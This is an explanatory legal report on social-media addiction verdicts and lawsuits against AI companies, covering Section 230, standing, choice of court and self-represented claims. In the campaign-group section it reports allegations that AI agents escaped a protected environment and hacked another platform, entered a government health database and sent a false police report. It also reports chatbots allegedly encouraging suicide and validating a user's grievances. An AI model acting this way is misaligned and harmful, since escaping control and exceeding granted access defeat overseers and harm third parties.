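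The claimant, a 20-year-old woman called K.G.M. in the court papers, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her anxiety and depression. Her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts to a feed, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. They took two claims to trial, negligence and negligent failure to warn. Neither was a claim for strict product liability, so the jury did not have to decide whether Instagram or YouTube is a product.

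In *P.F. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta asked Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court to end the case before trial, arguing that infinite scroll had only led the plaintiff, K.G.M., to content. Judge Kuhl refused, writing that a feature that drives a user to keep watching can itself cause harm, even if the content is also harmful. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll hurt her, and an expert witness was prepared to testify that such features can cause this kind of injury, so the judge left the question of causation to the jury.

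Meta argued that the First Amendment protected its feed in the same way as an editor's choice of what to print. The judge answered that features like endless scrolling affect users "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed". Meta also argued that a warning would have been useless because K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service. Her mother had testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known the risks, and the judge also left the jury to decide whether a warning would have made a difference.

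TikTok and Snap settled before the trial for undisclosed sums. The trial of Meta and YouTube lasted five weeks, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), though the claimant's lawyers count seven weeks of testimony in the Lanier Law Firm's *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, gave evidence. Jody Godoy of Reuters reported that Judge Kuhl repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content.

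For each company, the jurors had to decide whether it had been negligent and whether its negligence was a substantial factor in causing K.G.M.'s harm. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, or even the main one. On 25 March 2026 they answered yes to both questions for both companies. They awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. They also found malice, oppression and fraud, which allowed them to award punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta's share of the $6 million total was $4.2 million.

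Both companies asked the judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June. She found substantial evidence that the designs of Instagram and YouTube had each harmed K.G.M., regardless of the content K.G.M. saw, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She also upheld the punitive damages. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube did so on 13 July. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that the companies' arguments would come in later filings.

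### New Mexico and the settlement with 47 states

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in a case brought by the state of New Mexico found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and imposed a $375 million penalty. Because the state sought to penalize Meta's conduct rather than obtain compensation for an injury, it did not have to prove that a particular app caused a particular child's depression, which was the hardest part of K.G.M.'s case. Meta said it would appeal.

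Many other states had sued Meta in Judge Gonzalez Rogers's court. She had ruled that Section 230 blocked their claims about some features but not others, and Meta tried to appeal before trial. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal on 10 August because it came too early. Meta had argued that Section 230 gives a company immunity from being sued at all, which a trial would destroy even if the company won. The judges held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, so an appeal after judgment is enough to protect it. They did not decide whether Section 230 covers the design of Instagram.

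Jury selection for the first of the states' trials was due two days later, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026). Before the end of the month, Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion and agreed to change the design of its services. The settlement averages about $360 million per state, slightly less than the jury had imposed in New Mexico, which has about two million people. The design changes matter because the K.G.M. verdict, like most damages awards, only required the companies to pay and left infinite scroll and autoplay in place.

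The pattern resembles the tobacco litigation, in which states recovered far more than any individual smoker and most settled before an appeal court had ruled on their legal theory. Meta also had a reason to settle that Galanter described in 1974, because losing to the states at trial and on appeal would have given thousands of other claimants a precedent to use against it.

### How far the law changed

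Neither the two verdicts nor the settlement binds another court. The legal argument behind K.G.M.'s case was also not new, since the Ninth Circuit had accepted a version of it in 2021 and Judge Kuhl had allowed claims over infinite scroll in 2023. Some commentators still treated the verdicts as a turning point. *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*, an opinion article in Bloomberg Government, said that jurors had begun to renegotiate the social contract for technology within 24 hours. This is wrong as a description of the law but reasonable as a description of corporate risk, because companies now know that a jury may side with a claimant on this theory.

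Appeal courts have changed the law, but only in some places. Probably the most important ruling of 2026 on this point was *Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). In April, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court allowed the state's attorney general to proceed with claims that Meta had engaged in unfair business practices in designing Instagram. The court reasoned that the claims concerned harm from Meta's own conduct and did not seek to hold it liable for other people's information. According to News From The States, this was the first time a state's full highest court had held that Section 230 does not block claims over specific features of an app. Goldman complained in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling severely limits the statute in Massachusetts and may have ended its use there. Meta has asked the US Supreme Court for more time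 to seek review.

| Appeal ruling | What it decided about Section 230 | Lower courts it binds |
|---|---|---|
| *Herrick* (2019) | It blocks a claim over missing safeguards against a user's posts | None |
| *Lemmon* (2021) | It does not block a claim over the company's own feature if the claim blames no user's post | Federal courts in nine western states |
| *Anderson* (2024) | It does not block a claim over a recommendation the user did not ask for | Federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware |
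| *Commonwealth v. Meta* (2026) | It does not block claims over Instagram's design features | Massachusetts state courts |
| *California v. Meta* (2026) | A company cannot appeal on this ground before judgment | Federal courts in nine western states |

The K.G.M. appeal could produce a California appellate ruling on Section 230. An earlier California appeal ruling, on claims by school districts, concerned the duty of care. Judge Kuhl sits in a state court, so she can treat *Lemmon* as persuasive but is not bound by it, whereas a published decision from the state's Court of Appeal would bind every trial judge in California. Meta says that the claimant's theory "attempts to improperly circumvent Section 230 and the First Amendment", and it expects to win.

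Meta's case on appeal is stronger than its record before Judge Kuhl suggests. Infinite scroll would not addict anyone without the videos and posts in the feed, so it harms users only through that content. In *Lemmon*, the danger was a speeding car, and the content of the message hardly mattered. K.G.M. says she was harmed by watching too much of what other people had posted. An appeals court could therefore accept *Lemmon* and still decide that her case is closer to *Herrick*.

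Her lawyers can reply that the same objection failed in *Lemmon*, where the court refused to extend the protection to everything that would not have happened without users' content. Judge Kuhl drew a similar line in an earlier ruling. Claimants may sue over the design or operation of a service, but may not hold the company liable for "allowing that content to exist" (Mekelburg, *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*). The jury's finding that design caused the harm helps K.G.M. because appeal judges largely accept findings of fact, but they will decide for themselves whether Section 230 covers infinite scroll, which is a question of law.

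### What carries over to AI

*Herrick* failed because someone other than Grindr had written the harmful words. In a typical chatbot case, the company's own model generated them, and the Ninth Circuit noted in *Lemmon* that Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for material it produced itself. Courts have not yet decided whether Section 230 protects generated text, since the user's question helps to shape the answer, but an AI company has a weaker claim to protection than Grindr or Meta did. *Anderson* helps claimants less than it first appears to, because it concerned a video that arrived unrequested, and a chatbot mostly responds to what a user types.

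The First Amendment is a bigger problem for claimants in AI cases than it was for K.G.M. Judge Kuhl could reject a First Amendment defence in K.G.M.'s case because the features at issue affected users whatever they were watching. A family that blames a chatbot's replies for a suicide objects to the words themselves, so it cannot argue, as the parents in *Lemmon* did, that no one was harmed by the message. Calling the reply the company's own speech, as in *Anderson*, would answer the Section 230 defence but would also concede that the reply is speech, which is the first point the company needs for its First Amendment defence.

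The claims that transfer most easily are about features that work much the same whatever the model writes. A parent who says that an app had no age check, or used constant notifications to draw a child back, could borrow much of K.G.M.'s case. Someone injured in an attack that a chatbot allegedly helped to plan would find that harder. Their lawyers might plead that the company should have built in a safeguard to end such conversations. Although the statute would be different, a judge could object, as the Second Circuit did to Herrick, that this design claim is really about content, because the missing safeguard matters only for the words it would have stopped.

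The Ninth Circuit's ruling on early appeals also applies to AI companies that rely on Section 230, at least in the federal courts of California and its neighbours. If a trial judge rejects the defence, the company must normally disclose its internal documents and go through a trial before an appeal court will consider the defence. That gives the company a strong reason to settle before an appeal, which would leave open whether the defence works against the next claimant.

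## Choosing the claimant, the defendant and the court

The choice of claimant, defendant and court in a test case over an AI model affects which laws apply, what a judge can order and whether the case is likely to reach an appeal. Four kinds of claimant are now suing AI companies: injured users or their bereaved families, bystanders harmed by someone else's use of a model, campaign groups, and state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers).

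Standing is the right to bring a particular claim, and usually only someone with an injury of their own has it. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

| | Injured user or family | Injured bystander | Campaign group | State attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Clear | Clear, though a duty of care is harder to prove | Doubtful, because the group needs a loss of its own | Comes from statute, with no personal injury needed |
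| Remedies | Damages, sometimes an injunction | Damages, sometimes an injunction | Mainly an injunction | Penalties and an injunction |
| Funding | Lawyers advance the costs for a share of any award | Same as for a user | Donations, sometimes a court award of legal fees | Public money, or private firms that take a share |
| Risk of arbitration | High if the user accepted such a clause | Low | Low, unless the group sues as a customer | Very low |
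| Pressure to settle | High | High | Low | Moderate |

An injured user is the most obvious claimant for a ruling on defects or causation. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 and blames GPT-4o, which he used through ChatGPT, for encouraging it. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, he seeks damages and an order requiring OpenAI to add safeguards for other users. If he settles, other users may get neither the safeguards nor a precedent. An offer of money is less likely to make a campaign group settle, because it is not claiming damages, but the group may have trouble showing that it has standing to sue.

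### Terms of service and the bystander's advantage

Users normally accept terms of service when they open an account, and these terms often require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge and jury. OpenAI's US terms have included such a clause and given new users 30 days to opt out. Arbitration would defeat the purpose of a test case because the hearings are usually private, the decision sets no precedent, and courts can overturn it only on narrow grounds. In September 2025, a mother who had sued Character Technologies told a US Senate hearing that the company was trying to force her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15. She said those terms capped the company's liability at $100.

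Users and their families can sometimes escape such clauses. A child can often cancel a contract. Whether a dead user's agreement binds the family depends on the state. California courts generally treat a wrongful-death claim as the family's own, so the agreement does not bind them. The Texas Supreme Court took the opposite view in *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009).

A bystander who never accepted the terms avoids this argument and any cap on damages or ban on class actions that the terms contain. The company also cannot accuse a bystander of breaking its rules. In November 2025, OpenAI defended itself against the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, by arguing that he had violated its terms of use.

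Several bystander cases are pending:

- Three suits in a Florida federal court concern the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. One claimant is a widow who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.
- In October 2026 a man sued OpenAI for allegedly fuelling his wife's delusions and her attempt to kill him.
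- A class action against xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, represents children who say that people used Grok to make sexual images of them. The class has thousands of members, according to Lieff Cabraser's *LCHB Files Class Action OBO Minor Victims* (2026).
- *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which people normally bring against someone who lent a car or a gun to an obviously dangerous person.

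The advantage has limits. A bystander who relies on a promise in the terms of service may have to accept the arbitration clause as well, so it is safer to rely only on duties that tort law imposes on everyone. More than a billion people use AI, so many bystanders also have accounts and may have agreed to arbitration when they signed up. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, when a man sued over his wife's death after a meal at a restaurant in a Disney resort. It argued that he had agreed to arbitration when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service, but dropped the argument after public criticism. Duty and causation are also harder for a bystander to prove, especially when the harm results from a crime.

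### Who organises the cases

A few organisations are behind most of the individual suits. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, describes its work as "a new frontier of public-interest litigation" in *Ensuring AI Safety*. In 2024 it filed what it calls the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. It has since filed about a dozen suits against OpenAI in California's state courts with other firms, and four more on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The husband's suit later that month brings the total to about 17. A San Francisco judge is handling many of these together as the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

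Its most frequent partner is the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that also represented K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube. The two organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025 and represent Lines. Edelson, a Chicago firm known for class actions against technology companies, represents Adam Raine's parents and the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. Lieff Cabraser, which brought the Grok class action, has more than 135 lawyers and says it has recovered over $133 billion for its clients.

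These repeat players can reuse research and expert witnesses and wait years for payment. They also choose their clients. A man named Hebert told Tech Observer that he had spent months approaching firms in the coordinated cases but none would represent him, so he sued without a lawyer.

### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. On 1 June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and helped mass shooters. It relies mainly on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. It also claims that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the whole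 community.

On 14 October eight more attorneys general, those of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, announced suits against OpenAI. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in their complaints, but each state sued separately in its own state court. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a claim about its testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

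Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reported the attorneys general's reasons for suing separately. Brenna Bird of Iowa said separate suits let each attorney general use their own state's consumer law. Mike Hilgers of Nebraska wanted Nebraska parents on the jury. Kris Kobach of Kansas thought it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 AI bills had not had a committee vote.

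An attorney general can sue without an injured client and, as in New Mexico's case against Meta, without proving that the product harmed a particular person. Users' arbitration clauses are also unlikely to block the suit. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a worker's agreement to arbitrate does not bind a federal agency that sues in its own name, and state courts have applied the same reasoning to state officials.

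The deception claims are less useful as test cases, because they mainly concern OpenAI's advertising. A state could win by showing that the company lied about safety, without any court deciding whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is protected speech. Florida's suit could settle more, because the state also asks the court to find that OpenAI breached a duty of care to Florida consumers (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). An appellate ruling on that point would help injured individuals in Florida. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, calls the suit a likely playbook for other claimants, whether or not the state wins.

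In September Florida went further and asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters the company had paused training its most capable models after that filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. If the filing caused the pause, Florida had already won part of what it wanted, but other claimants cannot cite the pause as precedent.

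### Can campaign groups sue to stop AI development?

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026). The groups are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their legal team.

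In *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC*, the groups allege both past harm and harm they fear. They allege that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. They say that in other incidents agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. To support their claims of future harm, they rely largely on statements by the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

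The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets a claimant borrow rules from other laws and sue over a breach of them. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

1. letting AI systems improve themselves
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
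3. releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. releasing systems that hack other people's computers
5. releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

Hacking is already illegal, but no well-known law forbids building a superintelligence. So the groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

Until 2004, anybody could sue under this statute on behalf of the public. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people and organisations that have "lost money or property" because of the practice. This is a problem for the four groups, because the incidents at the start of their complaint happened to other people. Unlike a hacked company, a group that worries about hacking may not have lost anything.

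Their best answer is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, a ruling by California's highest court. The association objected to a policy under which Aetna, a health insurer, threatened doctors who sent patients outside its network. The policy did not apply to the association itself, but its general counsel estimated that staff had spent 200 to 250 hours on the problem, including writing a guide for doctors and asking regulators to act. Justice Evans (2023) held for a unanimous court that diverted staff time can count as lost money or property, even when the staff are on fixed salaries. The loss can be tiny, but the organisation must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending must be separate from any lawsuit under the statute.

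Public Citizen seems likely to meet the mission condition because it has campaigned for consumers since 1971. A younger, single-issue group would face more questions, because Evans distinguished the doctors' association from organisations that exist mainly to sue. Only one of the four needs standing for the case to continue. The money Public Citizen spent on preparing the complaint does not count towards standing, but advice to the public about dangerous AI agents might.

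The companies can reply that campaigning is not the same as helping members. The doctors' association was serving its own members, and the court noted that a federal appeals court had once refused standing to a group when the only threat was to its "pure issue-advocacy". The companies can also dispute causation. A group that spent staff time on OpenAI's July incident has not necessarily lost anything because of Meta or SpaceX, and it would be hard to show a loss from a superintelligence that nobody has built.

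The third reply is that federal law has since become less favourable to the groups. The California court treated a line of federal decisions as persuasive, and those decisions all followed a 1982 Supreme Court case about housing discrimination. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court called that case unusual and said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The California decision interprets a California statute, so the 2024 ruling does not overrule it and it still binds the trial judge, but the companies now have a good reason to ask the state's highest court to reconsider.

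Public Citizen therefore plausibly has standing for the claims about hacking and loss of control, if it kept records of its work, but its standing for the claims about future systems is doubtful. Even with standing, the groups would have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry under a consumer statute. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were sceptical that anyone could sue before a disaster happens. Under the statute, private claimants such as these groups can get only an injunction or the return of money, not damages, and only government claimants can seek penalties.

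### Whom to sue

The developer is almost always the main defendant because it designed the model, holds its safety test records and can usually pay. Developers often consist of several companies, and a claimant who sues the wrong one may win a judgment against a company with no assets. Lines sued OpenAI's non-profit parent, its main operating company and the company he says owns the technology.

A deployer is a business that builds its own service on a developer's model. It may have chosen the age checks, the advertising and the instructions that shape the chatbot's character, so it can be the easier party to blame. As a commercial seller, it can also face strict product liability. But a small deployer may have little money, and it will probably blame the developer. Suing both prevents each from blaming a company that is not in court. When the developer runs the app itself, as OpenAI does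 with ChatGPT, there is no separate deployer to sue.

Owning shares in an AI company does not make an investor liable for the company's products, so the claimant needs evidence of the investor's own involvement. Lines's complaint describes Microsoft as a 27% owner of OpenAI's for-profit business and the supplier of the computers on which OpenAI built GPT-4o, but does not name Microsoft as a defendant. The estate of Suzanne Adams did sue Microsoft, alleging that it had approved GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut short the safety tests. In *Garcia*, the claimant sued both Google and Character Technologies, and in 2025 the judge let the claims against Google proceed, partly because Google had allegedly supplied components of the product.

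Executives can be liable for wrongs in which they personally took part, but not just because of their position. Lines alleges that Altman overruled OpenAI's safety team to release GPT-4o sooner. Florida alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features to launch. Naming an executive puts pressure on the company and focuses attention on who made the decisions. It also gives the defence another motion to file, especially if the case is brought outside the executive's home state, because the claimant must then show that the executive's own conduct was directed at the state where the case was filed. Lines avoided that problem by suing in California, where Altman lives.

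### State or federal court

A claimant can sue a company in its home state, or in a state where its conduct caused the injury. Most claims under state law can start in a state court, but the defendant can sometimes move them to the local federal court, which is called removal. The two main grounds for removal are that the claim depends on federal law, or that the parties are citizens of different states with more than $75,000 at stake. A defendant generally cannot use the second ground in its home state, which is one reason to sue OpenAI in San Francisco.

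Claimants usually resist removal, for several reasons:

- It costs time.
- A California civil jury needs only nine votes out of twelve, not the unanimity that federal courts normally require.
- Federal judges tend to be cautious about extending state law, whereas a state appeal court can make it.
- Federal courts have their own rules on standing, which can exclude a claim about future danger. In *Thele v. Google*, a privacy case over the Gemini model, a federal judge in California held in July 2026 that it is not enough to allege what an AI tool could do, according to Inside Class Actions.

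The standing rule might help the campaign groups stay in state court. If the companies removed the case to federal court and the judge found that the groups lacked standing under federal law, the judge would have to send the case back rather than dismiss it.

Florida planned for OpenAI to try to move the case to federal court. It sued in Highlands County, a largely rural area with thousands of ChatGPT's millions of users in the state. Because a state is not a citizen of any state, OpenAI could not remove the case on the ground of diversity of citizenship. The complaint also disclaimed any claim under federal law, but one of its ten counts rested on violations of a federal children's privacy law (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). OpenAI still removed the case. By July it was before Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, and Florida was asking for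 its return to state court (Breckenridge 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The federal court sent it back in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). After a delay of about three months, Florida filed its request in Highlands County on 28 September to halt OpenAI's development (WLRN 2026, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*).

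The choice of court does not always decide which state's law applies. Each state has rules for choosing the law in disputes that cross its borders, and a federal court uses the rules of the state where it sits. Many of these rules favour the state with the closest connection to the injury or the strongest interest in the case. One of the coordinated cases in California, for instance, concerns Zane Shamblin, who died in Texas, so OpenAI could argue that Texas law governs part of it. A user's terms of service may also specify a state's law, but a bystander has not agreed to those terms. The simplest test case has a claimant who was injured in the state whose law the organisers want to change and who sues in that state's courts. Lines fits this description, as a Californian suing Californian defendants in California.

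### Whose case is it?

The people who organise and pay for a test case may want something different from the client. Drawing on his experience as a civil rights lawyer, the legal scholar Derrick Bell argued in *Serving Two Masters* (1976) that lawyers in school desegregation cases kept pursuing racial balance when many of the Black parents they represented cared more about the quality of their children's schools. In an AI case, an advocacy group may want an appeal that a grieving family would rather avoid. A firm working for a share of the award may prefer a quick settlement, even if the family wants the company's documents to become public.

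The usual reply is that the client decides whether to settle. Under American rules of professional conduct, a third party who pays the lawyer also may not direct the lawyer's judgment. *Garcia* partly supports this reply, because Tech Justice Law's client settled before any appeal even though the organisation openly seeks to change the law. Few families could sue an AI company without an organisation willing to pay for the case.

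The right to refuse a settlement gives clients less protection early in the case, when the lawyer drafts the legal theory and recommends the defendants and the court. Most clients cannot judge whether a different plan would get them paid sooner. Before filing, a careful organiser would explain that a claim designed to set a precedent may take longer and carry more risk, and would offer the client a simpler claim.

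## Bringing a claim without a lawyer

Plaintiffs in the best-known cases against AI companies have lawyers, even though the companies are rich and the law is unsettled. For example, Tech Justice Law and Edelson represent Adam Raine's parents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A claimant is more likely to end up without a lawyer when the loss is small or the injury is hard to prove.

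The parents of Zane Shamblin had lawyers, although McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients, mistakenly says they "sued pro se", the American term for suing without a lawyer. Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law) lists the Shamblin complaint among the seven that it and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed in November 2025. A petition from later that month, attached to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also names both organisations and the Lanier Law Firm as the family's lawyers.

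### Why some claims find no lawyer

A lawyer who works for a share of the award earns nothing if the case fails. In an example with invented figures, a claimant loses $20,000 by following a chatbot's bad advice, the chance of winning is 30%, and the lawyer's share is one third. The expected fee is 0.3 × $20,000 × 1/3, or $2,000. If the expert witnesses cost $100,000, the lawyer would have to advance fifty times the expected fee.

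At the same odds, the lawyer's expected fee is a tenth of the damages. A claim would have to be worth $1 million for that fee to cover the cost of the experts, or about $700,000 if a winning client repaid that cost out of the award. At either figure, the lawyer would earn nothing for the work. A wrongful-death claim can be worth that much. The Shamblins' lawyers expected to go through terabytes of data and question numerous experts.

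Paul Hebert's claim is harder to finance. He alleges that ChatGPT caused him months of psychological harm in 2025, including a crisis at home that he survived, and that OpenAI ignored four written warnings that he was suicidal. He would have to show that the product caused his condition, probably with medical experts. The firms that turned him down may have had other reasons, but the cost of the case relative to what it might recover could be enough to explain their decisions.

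Some people with purely financial losses do find a lawyer. In July 2026 a California business owner sued OpenAI through a lawyer over ChatGPT's legal guidance, which allegedly included defective confidentiality agreements (*Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, Daily Journal, 2026). A business can lose far more than $20,000 to a bad contract, and a lawyer may take a case with poor odds to be early in a new field.

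### What the rules allow

Shah and Levy (2026) point out in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that the right to conduct one's own case in federal court dates from the Judiciary Act of 1789, which became law a day before Congress proposed the Bill of Rights. The right covers only one's own case. Without a law license, a parent generally cannot represent a child, an executor cannot represent an estate in which other people have a share, and nobody can represent a class. The result would bind people who never agreed to rely on an amateur.

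This bar rules out self-representation in much of the litigation over chatbots. The Shamblins are suing for their own loss and as successors to the claims their son would have had. Without a lawyer, they could have been confident of keeping only the claims for their own loss.

Federal judges must read a self-represented claimant's papers generously and often overlook technical defects. But they cannot supply missing facts, and the complaint must still describe a plausible claim. Filing it costs $405, about double the median fee in state courts. A claimant who swears that they cannot afford the fee may file without paying it first, much as Donoghue did in 1931, but the judge can dismiss a frivolous claim before the defendant answers. The waiver does not cover expert fees.

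In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins, though the loser may owe smaller costs such as transcript fees. In England the loser usually pays the winner's reasonable legal costs, which could be many times the value of a modest claim against an AI company. But in small claims, generally those up to £10,000, a losing party who behaves reasonably does not pay for the other side's lawyers. A person who sues over a personal injury and loses is also normally protected from paying the defendant's costs. They can lose that protection if a judge strikes out the claim for having no reasonable grounds, which is a real risk for anyone testing a new legal theory.

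### How self-represented claims end

For about two decades, roughly 11% of federal civil cases had a party without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that the share, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation, reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, and nearly all of the growth came from claimants. Before capable AI models appeared, only about 4% of cases in one main product-injury category involved a self-represented party, compared with 51% in a large category of civil-rights cases. Cohen-Sasson found in *The New Pro Se* (2026) that the share of tort cases with a self-represented claimant has risen by 5.23 percentage points since ChatGPT's release.

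Few of these claimants win a judgment. Shah and Levy looked at self-represented cases that ended within 180 days:

| Outcome | Before capable AI models | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | About 60% | 63% |
| Settled | About 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost outright | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won outright | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The table leaves out longer disputes, and some of the settlements must have been worth having. It also can't show how much a lawyer would have helped, because lawyers turn down weak claims and the people who bring them anyway then represent themselves.

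### Complaints written with AI

Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023. The share flagged then rose every year, from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and too few by self-represented claimants, so the share among self-represented claimants may well be higher.

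Whether AI caused the rise in self-representation is less certain. Tashea, a sceptic quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, accepts that people are drafting with AI but thinks debt and hardship may also be sending them to court. Self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, without help from chatbots, though their share of all cases hardly changed during the recession in that period. Cohen-Sasson also found that the proportion of self-represented cases with a fee waiver has fallen since ChatGPT's release, from 42.3% to 35.9%, whereas one would expect it to rise if poverty were the main cause. AI probably accounts for a good deal of the increase, but neither paper proves it.

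Complaints written with AI may cite more law without faring better in court. Cohen-Sasson scored self-represented complaints in civil-rights and miscellaneous statutory cases for three features of AI prose: even sentence lengths, certain characteristic words and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a court form, those with high scores had a median of 6.01 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.40 for the rest. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the high-scoring group's finished cases and 53.6% of the others. More of the high-scoring group's cases also ended before the defendant had answered. There were too few judgments to compare win rates.

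This does not show that using AI makes a claimant lose, because people with weaker claims may be more likely to draft with it. The sample also contained no tort cases. But the figures match what Colbert (*The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, 2026) noticed at a Minneapolis defence firm, where filings looked "increasingly professional while remaining legally unsound".

Invented citations are the best-known risk. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* describes a Missouri case in which a self-represented litigant had to pay $10,000 after citing decisions that did not exist. The same penalty would equal half of the $20,000 at stake for our hypothetical claimant.

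AI drafting has led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim against Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in 2024. She later gave ChatGPT her lawyer's emails, asked whether she was "being gaslighted", and got the answer yes. She dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case, using ChatGPT to help draft 21 motions and eight notices and statements. Her briefs had scales-of-justice emojis in the headers and at least one garbled citation, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*.

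In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit*, 2026), accusing it of interfering with the settlement, abusing the court process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI replied, according to RTÉ, that Dela Torre "was entitled to represent herself" and to use ChatGPT to do it, and that she was responsible for her own arguments.

### A claim that worked: Moffatt v. Air Canada

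Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of $1,630.36 (all sums here are Canadian) and applied on 17 November. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

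Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims quickly and informally, and decided this one on paper. Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal theory. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, supplied one, negligent misrepresentation. It has five elements, and he found them all:

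1. **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was dealing with a customer.
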